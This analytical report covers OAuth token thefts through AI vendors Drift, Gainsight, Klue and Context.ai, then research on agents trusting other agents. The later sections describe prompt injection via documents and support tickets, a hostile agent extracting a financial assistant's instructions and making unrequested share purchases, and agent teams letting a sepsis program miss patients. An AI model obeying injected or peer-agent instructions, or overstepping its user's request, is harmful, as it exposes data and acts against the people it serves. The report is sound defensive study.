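Cloudflare, which provides security and network services to websites, published a detailed account of its own case (Cloudflare, 2025). It had used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it. The intruder entered Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant on August 12, spent several days exploring it, and returned on August 17 to copy the text of support cases, which took just over three minutes. The intruder then deleted the record of the copying job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

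Cloudflare learned of the theft only on August 23, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it. Because Salesforce had issued the tokens, they would have passed every check that failed in the forgery cases, and a search of Salesforce's records would have shown nothing wrong. Nobody had to enter a password or a second factor, so there was no unusual sign-in to trigger an alert. Microsoft (2026), which reviewed the Drift, Gainsight and Klue incidents together, reports that the attackers' activity often looked like legitimate use because it came through apps that customers had approved.

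The one visible difference between genuine Drift traffic and the attackers' was the network address it came from. Salesloft told customers that genuine traffic came only from a known list of addresses, so they should treat any use of a Drift token from elsewhere as suspect. If customers had restricted Drift's access to those addresses beforehand, the stolen tokens would have been much less useful.

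### Cutting off access

Salesloft and Salesforce each say they detected the activity. On August 20 they revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Google says the attacks stopped then. Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift, which meant giving it new tokens. In hindsight this was risky, because Mandiant dates the intrusion as continuing for another two weeks. Salesforce removed that risk on its side on August 28 by disabling Drift's connection altogether. None of the published accounts mentions theft of the new tokens.

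At first Salesloft believed that the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28 Google reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's other integrations, and that on August 9 they had used some to read email in what Google called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift. Elastic, a software company, had received no warning but checked because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce data was safe and that one email account had been exposed.

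The revocation on August 20 had not covered these other tokens, because Salesforce could cancel only those it had issued. Google had to cancel the tokens for its mailboxes. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves, and Salesloft had to ask them to replace those keys one by one. Salesloft eventually replaced its own central credentials, took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

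Counts of the victims vary widely. Google told reporters that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, while Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers to "a small number of customers". The two accounts may be consistent, because Google counted organizations that the attackers might have reached, and several hundred could be a small share of Salesforce's customers. Information Security Buzz reports 760 companies and 1.5 billion records. According to The Hacker News (2025), 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. By any of these counts, a break-in at one shared vendor exposed many companies.

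### Passwords in the support records

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. After copying a company's data, the attackers searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Such credentials can end up in support records. Cloudflare, for example, doesn't ask its customers for passwords or keys, but customers trying to fix a problem sometimes paste them into a support request, either alone or as part of a log.

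Cloudflare searched its stolen records and found 104 tokens that customers could use to control its services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. If a customer had mentioned a password for another company's service in a support request, only the customer could replace it. Cloudflare notified customers on September 2, sixteen days after the intruder copied the records. A customer who had shared such a password may never have heard of Drift. The customer had trusted Cloudflare with the password, Cloudflare had stored it with Salesforce, and Salesforce had given it to whoever held Drift's token.

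There is some evidence that the attackers tried to use the credentials they found. On August 9, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant, they tested an invalid token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it but thinks it could have come from another Drift customer's data. In late August, Mandiant told CyberScoop that it had not seen any further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations. It was still early, though, and a later break-in with a stolen password might not be traceable to Drift. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most of the companies searched their records for customers' secrets and warned those customers, but that it was not yet clear whether they had done so in time.

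### What the AI had to do with it

The intruder took the tokens from the systems around Drift's AI and used them without it. Published accounts give no indication that the AI played any part in the theft, either by being tricked into revealing data or by making a bad decision. Press coverage that linked the breach to an AI agent was accurate but could mislead.

The damage came from the access tokens that Salesloft stored so that Drift could work. Cloudflare used Drift to connect with website visitors, but Drift's token could also read the text of support cases. A token with a narrower scope might have let Drift do the same job while exposing much less data. Access would be harder to narrow for an agent with broader tasks.

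Salesloft also sells other AI agents, which do things like research potential customers and personalize emails. While Salesforce kept Salesloft's apps disconnected, Salesloft assured customers that these agents were unaffected and would keep working on data already copied from Salesforce. Revoking a vendor's tokens therefore does not remove the data the vendor already has. The vendor may also use other companies to process data. In 2026 Salesloft announced that three more companies, including the chatbot company Ada, would process data for its services, so a Drift customer that read the announcements would have known about them.

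### Gainsight: tokens up to eight years old

Gainsight sells software that helps companies track their customer relationships. On November 19, 2025, Salesforce warned Gainsight that someone was using its Salesforce connector's tokens from network addresses that were not Gainsight's. (Gainsight's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2025) dates this warning to November 21, probably by mistake, since Unit 42 (2025), a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, dates Salesforce's public advisory to November 20.) Salesforce revoked all the connector's tokens and removed Gainsight's apps from its marketplace.

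The day after Salesforce's warning, people who identified themselves as the attackers emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. The tokens dated from October 2017 to August 2023, according to Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, an account by its chief technology officer. The attackers had tested about 250 tokens on October 22 and used the ones that still worked from November 16 to 19.

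Other sources give different dates. *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports that Salesforce confirmed unauthorized access between October 23 and November 19. Help Net Security's *Gainsight breach* reports that the technical evidence Salesforce released begins on November 8. Every start date except Gainsight's own gives the attackers at least eleven days before Salesforce stopped them.

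Nobody has established where the tokens came from. Mandiant found no sign of an intruder in Gainsight's logs, but the logs went back only one year and the newest token was more than two years old. BeyondMachines reports that the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have reached about 285 Salesforce accounts through Gainsight by using secrets stolen in the Drift campaign. This is possible, because Gainsight had itself been a victim of the Drift breach, but the evidence for it is weak. Gainsight found that the full set of tokens had existed in its systems only around August 2023, so attackers in 2025 would have had to find an old copy somewhere else.

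The number of companies that lost data is also unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gainsight Cyber-Attack Affects More Salesforce Customers* reports that Salesforce first gave Gainsight a list of three affected customers and later a longer one. Gainsight's chief executive wrote in *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) that the company knew of "only a handful of customers" whose data was affected. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025). Gainsight also states that customers had replaced about 77% of the 285 tokens by late November, which leaves about 66. If the replaced tokens no longer worked, only those 66 could have given access to data, and the true number would be well below Google's.

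Gainsight blames long-lived tokens, which stayed valid until someone revoked or replaced them. It acknowledges that a token from 2017 was still usable in 2025 and says such tokens were common practice because frequent expiry can break integrations. It now replaces tokens every few hours, restricts the IP addresses from which they can be used, and allows each refresh token to be used only once.

Customers could have protected themselves too. After the Drift breach, Cloudflare advised companies to replace the credentials of every app connected to Salesforce, not just Drift's. If a company had done this in September and revoked the old tokens, attackers could not have used a token stolen in 2023 to access its data afterward.

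### Klue: security companies lose their sales data

Klue gathers information about competitors for its customers' sales teams and supplies it partly through a Salesforce app called Battlecards. On June 11, 2026, attackers used a stolen GitHub access token to add code to the part of Klue's systems that connects to other services. The code collected customers' tokens, which the attackers used to copy sales records from Salesforce.

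Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that Salesforce alerted Klue on June 12, and that Klue shut down the affected servers and replaced its credentials that morning. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) instead dates the revocation for all customers to June 13. Sources also disagree about who noticed first. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) credits the security firm ReliaQuest and lists it among the victims. But ReliaQuest states that it doesn't use Klue and was not affected, and Klue credits Salesforce.

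*Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, a ReliaQuest report by McCabe and Feminella (2026), describes attackers copying data through automated requests for about 24 hours without setting off the usual alarms. At one point they made nearly a thousand requests in 15 minutes. McCabe and Feminella say the alarms didn't go off because companies watch connected apps much less closely than they watch employees' accounts.

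As with Salesloft, the first step remains unexplained. Huntress, a security company and one of the victims, traced the break-in to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype, abandoned and never switched off, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). In its final account, Klue mentions only a previously compromised GitHub token, which may be the same credential. CrowdStrike, which investigated for Klue, could not determine how the intruder had obtained the token.

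FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) counts more than a dozen organizations that confirmed they were affected. Many of them sell security products, including Huntress, Tanium, Recorded Future, BeyondTrust and the password manager LastPass. Their expertise did little to protect Salesforce data that could be accessed with a token Klue held. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but found no loss of passwords, payment card data or information from its security products.

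Klue warned its customers on June 13 but did not specify which of them the attackers had reached. On June 16, Huntress staff began receiving extortion emails that gave the company 48 hours to respond. Salesforce disabled the Battlecards connection the next day. Klue's chief executive publicly acknowledged the breach on June 19, after several victims had done so. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) quotes him as writing that the interconnection of modern software "doesn't change our accountability".

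### What changed between the incidents

| | Drift | Gainsight | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known use of stolen tokens, by the vendor's dates | August 8–18, 2025 | October 22 – November 19, 2025 | June 11–12, 2026 |
| Who noticed | Salesloft and Salesforce both say they did | Salesforce | Salesforce, by Klue's account |
| Time from first known use to revocation | 12 days | 28 days, or 3 from the start of the main theft | 1 or 2 days |
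| Affected organizations | Over 700 potentially, 22 confirmed early on | Over 200 potentially, "a handful" confirmed | More than a dozen confirmed |
| Origin of the tokens | Drift's systems at AWS | Unknown | Klue's integration service |

Salesforce appears to have become faster at noticing misuse, though three incidents are too few to be sure. Each time, it cut off one vendor's app after the theft and stressed that the attackers had not exploited a flaw in its platform. Nobody has shown that they did, but the platform allowed tokens to stay valid for eight years. People affected by the Drift breach have sued Salesforce and Salesloft.

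Monitoring has also improved. Microsoft worked with Salesforce to get more detailed records into Microsoft's security software, which can now show in near real time which connected app is making requests and what permissions it has. It can also find apps that still have access after months without use. Like the mailbox log that helped the State Department in 2023, this monitoring depends on a separate product, in this case Salesforce's event monitoring. Even near-real-time alerts might not have stopped the intruder who copied Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes.

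Vendors were slower to learn from one another. After its breach, Salesloft stopped using GitHub personal access tokens, which its intruder had used to search for secrets, and disclosed the change in the summary of Mandiant's investigation. Klue was still using them nine months later, when an intruder used one to enter its systems, and blocked them only after that intrusion.

Customers also made changes. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools and apologized to its customers. It disconnected every outside app from Salesforce, reconnected them one at a time with new credentials and stricter controls, and began replacing the credentials weekly. This was a lot of work, and Cloudflare still depends on each vendor to guard its current tokens.

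A company has more control over what a stolen token can reach. HackerOne, for example, runs programs in which researchers report security flaws in its customers' products, and those reports would be very valuable to an attacker. Its rules prohibited storing the reports in its sales system. According to HackerOne's *Security Advisory*, the Klue attackers copied contact details and sales records from that system, but a preliminary investigation found no sign that they had seen any information about its customers' flaws.

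## An overbroad consent grant: Context.ai and Vercel in 2026

The companies that lost data through Drift, Gainsight and Klue had chosen those vendors, but Vercel had never hired Context.ai, a small company that makes AI agents. A Vercel employee had signed up for one of Context.ai's products with a work account and given it broad access. In March 2026 someone broke into Context.ai and apparently stole the employee's token, which gave the attacker a way into Vercel. Vercel hosts websites for other companies, and the attacker read passwords and keys belonging to some of these customers, most of whom had probably never heard of Context.ai.

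### From a sign-up to customers' keys

The product was AI Office Suite, released in June 2025. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) describes it as a consumer workspace where AI agents helped build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Context.ai provided this feature through a service run by another company, which it doesn't name. The Vercel employee may not have known that this company was involved.

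According to Context.ai, at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The account was on Google Workspace, Google's email, calendar and file service for organizations. In March 2026 an intruder got into Context.ai's AWS systems. Context.ai believes the intruder took some users' tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Workspace tenant.

Vercel (2026) reports in its security bulletin that the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved through Vercel's systems until they could read customers' environment variables. These are settings that customers store with Vercel for their websites to use, and they often include passwords and keys for databases, payment services and other systems. The attacker read settings that customers had not marked as "sensitive", an option that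 prevented anyone from reading a setting back.

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypted all of these settings in storage (Help Net Security, *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*). The encryption did not protect the unmarked ones, because Vercel's own systems could decrypt them and the attacker was inside those systems.

Vercel has not disclosed how the attacker got from Google to Vercel. A token for reading someone's email or files does not normally let its holder sign in to other services, so the attacker needed another way in. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests single sign-on, credentials found in the employee's email or files, or another connected tool.

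| Authority granted by | Granted to | What it allowed | Who could have revoked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee, within Vercel's Google settings | Context.ai | The Workspace permissions its app requested (list not public) | The employee, Vercel's administrators, Context.ai or Google |
| Context.ai | The unnamed service that linked its agents to other applications | Not public | Context.ai |
| Vercel | The employee's Vercel account | The employee's access to Vercel's systems | Vercel |
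| Vercel's customers | Vercel | Storing their settings and decrypting the unmarked ones | Each customer, by removing settings or marking them sensitive |
| Databases and other services | Vercel's customers | Whatever each stored key opened | The customer or the service that issued the key |

Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their Vercel accounts, would not be enough, because the stolen keys would still work at the services that had issued them. Nobody could cancel all the keys at once, so customers had to replace them one by one.

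Vercel first said that "a limited subset" of customers was affected, and later found a small number of others. It also found some accounts that attackers seemed to have compromised separately, without going through Vercel's systems. Rauch said the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and that there were signs of malware spreading to computers and looking for keys to Vercel accounts, according to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed*.

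Vercel maintains Next.js, a widely used tool for building websites, so an attacker who altered it could have reached many sites. Vercel checked its published packages with GitHub, Microsoft and others and found no tampering. Someone using the name ShinyHunters offered data from the breach for $2 million, though the ShinyHunters group denied involvement.

### What the employee approved

The Tom's Hardware headline *AI cloud company Vercel breached after employee grants AI tool unrestricted access* goes beyond the evidence. Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, quotes Context.ai as writing that the employee enabled "allow all" on all *requested* Workspace permissions. By that account, the employee accepted everything the app requested, which may be less than everything Google can grant. Neither company has published the list of permissions.

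The employee may have been able to accept only some of the permissions. According to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, when an app requests several kinds of access to a user's data, the consent screen generally lets the user approve each one separately. But that is general guidance for developers, and nobody has published the screen this employee saw. Agarwal thinks it is easy to tick every box when trying to get an AI tool to work, and blames the defaults rather than the employee. Users also can't easily tell which of the agent's features will stop working if they refuse a permission.

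The employee may have given access more than once. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Context.ai also had a Chrome extension, which came with a separate consent grant for reading Google Drive files. The security firm OX Security believes the employee's involvement began with installing this extension. Context.ai did not mention an extension in its statement of April 19.

### How one employee's consent exposed the company

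An ordinary employee's consent gives an app no more access than the employee has. Push Security (2026), which sells software for controlling such connections, points out that this access is still broad, since it includes shared drives, shared calendars and every document that colleagues have shared with the employee. A single Google Drive permission can let an app read, change and delete all those files.

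In practice, one employee can bind an organization. Google accepts the employee's approval of an app unless an administrator has restricted it, and the organization bears the consequences. The token works even if the employee didn't have the employer's permission to approve the app.

SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) describes the employee's click as creating a new dependency. The safety of Vercel's Workspace now depended partly on Context.ai's servers and its staff's computers, and nobody at Vercel had assessed either. SpecterOps argues that calls for narrower permissions are correct but do not address this larger problem. The argument suits its business, since it sells software for mapping such dependencies, but the point is sound. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but they would not have made Vercel aware that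 Context.ai had access.

Vercel could have found out, however, because Google gives administrators a list of the outside apps that have accessed their organization's data. A new app typically appears there within a day or two. Administrators can mark each app as trusted, limited or blocked. They can also block every app they have not reviewed, so that staff have to request approval first. Agarwal argues that this setting alone would have prevented the employee's grant. That seems right, because Google would not have issued a token for the thief to steal.

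Sources disagree on the default setting. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes access to unreviewed apps as blocked by default, whereas Agarwal writes that many organizations' default settings let staff approve any app. The default may vary between accounts or have changed over time. Vercel has not published its settings, but they evidently allowed this grant.

If a company blocks unreviewed apps, staff have to wait for approval, and some will look for another way to use the agent they want. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a somewhat promotional article from October, lists several. An employee can save a work password in an agent's browser, create a long-lived key for the agent, or run it on a laptop that is already signed in. If the agent uses the password, the login looks like the employee's own. A strict rule on consent grants could therefore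 lead some staff to use agents in ways that administrators are less likely to notice.

There is little good evidence on how often employees grant AI tools broad access. Push Security finds an average of 17 AI apps connected to each organization's Microsoft and Google accounts, and guesses that most organizations have approved only one or two. This suggests that employees connect many AI tools, but the count covers only organizations that Push Security can observe, and it includes both narrow and broad grants.

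### Two accounts of who was responsible

Each company put at least some of the blame on the other, as CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* observed. Vercel wrote that the incident "originated with a compromise of Context.ai". Context.ai replied that Vercel was not its customer, that a Vercel employee had granted the permissions, and that Vercel's settings appeared to have allowed the employee to do so.

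Both accounts can be true, because Vercel's explains where the attack started and Context.ai's explains why it could reach Vercel. The intruder could not have stolen the token if Context.ai had kept them out, or if Vercel had blocked unreviewed apps, since Context.ai would then have had no token for a Vercel account. Push Security also faults both companies, though it criticizes Context.ai more.

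Context.ai had let someone sign up with a Vercel work account and then held a token that could open Vercel's data. It needed to protect that token equally well whether or not Vercel was a paying customer. Context.ai's point that Vercel was not a customer explains only why Vercel had never vetted Context.ai.

Vercel alone was responsible for how it stored its customers' keys. At the time of the breach, a new setting was readable unless the customer marked it as sensitive. Trend Micro argues that few people use a protection they have to switch on separately for every secret. According to The Hacker News, Vercel announced on April 20 that it would make new settings sensitive by default. If Vercel had done this years earlier, the attacker would probably have found much less.

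Neither company's statement blames Google, although Google ran the system that displayed the consent screen, issued the token and later accepted it from a thief. Google has a good defense, since the token was genuine, the employee had approved it, and Vercel could have used a Google setting to prohibit such approvals. Google may have had no more reason to suspect this token than Salesforce at first had to suspect Drift's.

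But Google also designs the consent screen, decides how much each permission covers, and sets the default for apps that an administrator has never considered. When one permission covers every file a user can open, an agent that needs a few documents may end up with access to thousands. Google reviews some apps and labels them verified, but neither company says whether Context.ai's app was one of them. Even if it was, a review before the breach would have done little to predict whether someone would later break into Context.ai's servers.

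### A month without a warning

Context.ai discovered the intrusion in March 2026. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the AWS environment and the consumer product. It says it learned only on April 19, from Vercel and its own further investigation, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. It then contacted the other customers it believed were affected.

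Context.ai gives no exact date for the discovery, so the delay could have been from 19 to 49 days. Its Chrome extension disappeared from Google's store on March 27. If it was removed because of the breach, the delay was at least 23 days, but Push Security notes that it is unclear who removed the extension or why.

If Context.ai's account is accurate, it failed to discover the theft rather than concealing it. But it had reason to act without proof of theft. It knew that an intruder had been inside the systems of a product built to act in users' other accounts, so it had good reason to assume that the tokens had been stolen. It was also closing the product, so cancelling every token would have caused its users almost no disruption. Shutting down the servers did not cancel the tokens, which Google had issued. In its statement, Context.ai does not mention cancelling any tokens in March.

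It is unclear how much an earlier warning would have helped. Trend Micro dates the attacker's entry into the Workspace account to March, but neither company gives a date. If the attacker used the token within hours of stealing it, cancelling it days later would not have protected that account, but it might still have let Vercel stop the attacker before any customer lost a key.

A warning in March might not have reached Vercel anyway. Context.ai's relationship was with the employee, so a notice to its users would have gone only to that person, who might have ignored it or not thought to tell the security team. Context.ai could have recognized the employer from the work account and written to Vercel directly, but it had no contract with Vercel that would have prompted it to do so.

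Outside researchers believe someone could have raised the alarm even earlier. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that in February, malware that steals saved passwords infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been looking for Roblox cheats. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* dates the alleged infection to February 17. Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that this gave the attacker a way into Context.ai, mainly because it has no record of any other such infection at the company.

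This is plausible but unproven. Neither Context.ai's April 19 statement nor Vercel's bulletin mentions the infection. Trend Micro lists it as confirmed by Context.ai, but Help Net Security noted on April 21 that Context.ai's updated advisory did not explain how the attacker got in. Hudson Rock sells information about stolen passwords, so it benefits when a famous breach involves them. It says it had held this employee's stolen passwords for over a month and that acting on them quickly could have prevented the attack. It doesn't say whether it tried to warn Context.ai.

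Vercel's customers may have been exposed for some time before Vercel told them. One customer reported receiving an alert from OpenAI on April 10 that an OpenAI key had leaked. The customer said the key had never existed anywhere but at Vercel, which did not disclose the breach until nine days after the alert. Trend Micro, which drew attention to the report, cautions that it comes from a single customer and does not prove that Vercel already knew.

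Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026, almost six months after disclosing it, and said it had finished all its remedial work. Its bulletin still does not give the number of customers affected or the date the attacker first got in.

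## When agents believe other agents: experiments and disclosed flaws

The attackers who stole tokens from Drift, Gainsight, Klue and Context.ai did not need to deceive any agent. An agent can also do harm with its own valid token by carrying out a request just because another agent made it. In the calendar example, company D's booking agent might ask vendor B's agent for a full year of the employee's appointments when it needs only one week, and B's agent might send them. Nobody would have stolen or forged anything, and cloud service C would record an ordinary request. Researchers have looked for this failure since 2025, and their results conflict more than the headlines suggest.

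### The 2025 experiment with peer agents

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 language models would run malicious software on the computer that hosted them. The instruction to do so came directly from a user, from hidden text in a document, or from a second agent that had read such a document. In the main tests, the agents could run almost any program on the machine.

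Seventeen of the 18 models ran the software at least once when a user asked, 15 did so because of a document, and all 18 did when another agent asked. Llama 4 refused every time in the first two tests but complied with the other agent. Lupinacci and colleagues concluded that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and suggested that safety training mostly covers conversations with people.

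The researchers tried six wordings up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if even one attempt worked. Their detailed results also allow a count by pairs of model and wording. The software ran in about 74% of pairs when a user asked, 58% when the instruction was in a document and 81% when another agent asked. Overall, models obeyed another agent only slightly more often than a user. The difference was much larger for some of the models that resisted users best. Claude 4 Sonnet complied with one of the six wordings from a user but four from another agent, and Llama 4 went from none to four. Several other models complied slightly less with an agent than with a user.

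The experiment also changed more than who sent the command. In their instructions, the developers told the agent running the software that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The other agent then sent only the command, whereas in the tests with users and documents, the command came with pushy demands to act at once, which may have made the models suspicious. The higher compliance could therefore come from the plainer request, or from the agent doing the job its instructions described. A fairer test would have a person and an agent send the same plain command.

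The attack's success also depended on the agent's tools. When the researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for a simple network check, the attack through another agent failed on all three, but it worked on all three again with a more flexible tool.

Both agents belonged to one system. Lupinacci and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen between agents in different organizations, but they did not test this. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

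### Tests on newer models

Some newer evidence points the other way. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, for example by winning a promotion that displaces one's boss. They wrote 696 requests in two versions, one from a person and one from a self-declared AI agent.

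The models refused agents more often than people in every category. For requests to take power from someone else, the odds of refusal were about 2.1 times as high when the requester was an agent. Doubling the odds would raise a 20% refusal rate to about 33%. For requests that shifted no power, the odds were about 1.4 times as high. On the power-related requests, the gap in refusals between agents and people was larger for more capable models.

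This is good evidence against a general tendency to obey other agents, but it comes from an artificial setting. Each model answered one chat message, with no tools and with its reasoning switched off, and no request involved illegal means. The model also knew little about the requester beyond its claim to be an agent. Martorell and colleagues point out that refusing agents more often could encourage them to pose as people, making it harder for a service to know who is asking.

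*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) found a similar wariness. In games that involved entrusting money to another player, most models sent more to humans than to agents.

Models may still be more careless with agents in other ways. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, argues that models leak more personal data when they believe the recipient is an agent. The proposed reason is that human graders penalize such leaks during training but grade only conversations between models and people. By the paper's definition, a model shows the effect if it leaks more to agents in even one context, so a model can show it and still be careful most of the time.

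An agent's place in a hierarchy also seems to affect whether it complies with another agent's requests. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent asked another for things that models should refuse, some as mild as a dirty joke. Agents were more likely to comply when the researchers gave them the lower status. Many companies use a similar hierarchy, with one agent assigning tasks to others.

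Agents also tend to check a partner less often once it has proved reliable. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often six models checked on a partner in repeated games. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game when it had no history with its partner, but only 1.3 when the partner had proved reliable. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Checking a reliable partner less often is sensible and saves effort, but an agent with a long clean record would be especially useful to an attacker who took it over. Klue's customers, too, had a working relationship with a real vendor before an intruder got into its systems.

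An agent's role may matter more than who is asking, which would explain most of these results. A model may be wary of an unknown agent in a chat but go along with one if the model's developer has told it to carry out other agents' tasks, or if the two have worked together before. This is only an inference, because the studies used different models, tasks and measures. If it is right, company agents are at greater risk than chat experiments suggest, because their developers often build them to cooperate.

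### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also let one another's mistakes through when no attacker is involved. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using five models from Anthropic's Claude family. In the programming tasks, each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

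One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit. The researchers ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times.

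With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the model's capability or from how well a single agent does.

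Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. These differences statistically accounted for about 84% of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. Another model classified the behavior from transcripts. It knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its judgment, although it had to support each finding with quotations.

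Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A safety specification that the manager wrote and gave to everyone raised it by about 15 points. Using both raised it by about 32 points, while using a single agent instead of a team raised it by 24.

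All the agents in these teams worked for one principal, and the programmers shared their files. In a delegation chain across companies, each agent would usually see less of the whole task, so diffusion of responsibility seems at least as likely, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this. Their best remedy, the safety lead, would also be hard to copy across companies. The safety lead could fix anything because one team owned the whole program, but company A cannot appoint an agent to change vendor B's or company D's systems. If it could, that agent would hold dangerously broad permissions. Companies could more easily share a written specification, for example in a contract, but this was the weaker of the two measures in the sepsis task.

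### ServiceNow's agents: one agent recruits another

ServiceNow provides cloud software that companies use for IT support and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share tasks. In 2025 AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud services, showed how an attacker could exploit this.

In the test, a user with few rights put instructions for agents into a support ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorize the ticket, the agent followed those instructions and got a more powerful agent to copy the contents of a confidential ticket to a place where the first user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against such instructions was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave a user administrator rights and emailed company records to outsiders.

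The agents acted with the administrator's authority because the administrator had started the task. This is the confused deputy problem again, but the second agent made it worse. The first agent's job was only to read and summarize tickets, and it relied on the second to do the copying. Limiting an agent to a narrow job offers little protection if it can pass requests to an agent with broader powers.

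ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Aaron Costello, who did the research, agreed that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" (The Hacker News, 2025). The behavior came from default settings that placed agents in the same team and let them discover one another. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors for such behavior, recommends putting agents in small separate teams and having a person approve powerful actions.

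Customers can change these settings, so ServiceNow can reasonably argue that customers are responsible for doing so. But AppOmni reports that users often don't realize their agents share a team, and people can't be expected to change a setting they don't know about. Vercel's customers had a similar problem with the optional protection for their keys.

The agents in AppOmni's test and the user who wrote the ticket all belonged to one organization. Suppliers or customers might be able to do the same at a company that lets them submit tickets, but AppOmni did not report testing this.

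In October 2025, AppOmni told ServiceNow about a different flaw, which let attackers impersonate other users. ServiceNow patched it, and TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and no known exploitation. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), lists Now Assist's agents among the affected products. As in the forged token cases, the system failed to establish who was making a request, and the flaw did not involve one agent believing another. ServiceNow treated the recruitment of agents as a feature to configure rather than a defect like this one.

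### Agent session smuggling: a hostile agent from outside

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 tested a situation closer to the one between vendor B and company D. The test used Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents from different makers and organizations work together. Underhill (2025) reported the findings in *When AI Agents Go Rogue* on November 3.

Unit 42 built a financial assistant that could call on a malicious research assistant for market news. In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions until the financial assistant had disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, it got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The user received the news as expected, and a typical chat window would not have shown the rest of the exchange. Unit 42 calls this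 attack agent session smuggling, because the hostile agent slips instructions into a conversation that the other agent started.

A malicious agent can adapt to the answers it receives and build up trust over several exchanges, whereas a malicious document has only one chance to mislead an agent. Unit 42 says the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, which is one reason it chose a protocol meant for use across organizations. Unit 42 set up both agents itself, and two demonstrations are too few to establish how often such an attack would succeed. Unit 42 had not seen the method used in a real attack.

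Unit 42 did not consider this a flaw in Agent2Agent and directed its advice to the companies that run agents. It suggests requiring each agent to prove its identity cryptographically, though it acknowledges that this does not help when someone has taken over a trusted agent. It also suggests comparing each incoming instruction with the user's original request and ending the conversation if the instruction strays too far. A request for market news, for instance, gives an agent no reason to buy shares. Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defense, provided it happens through a separate channel the model cannot influence.

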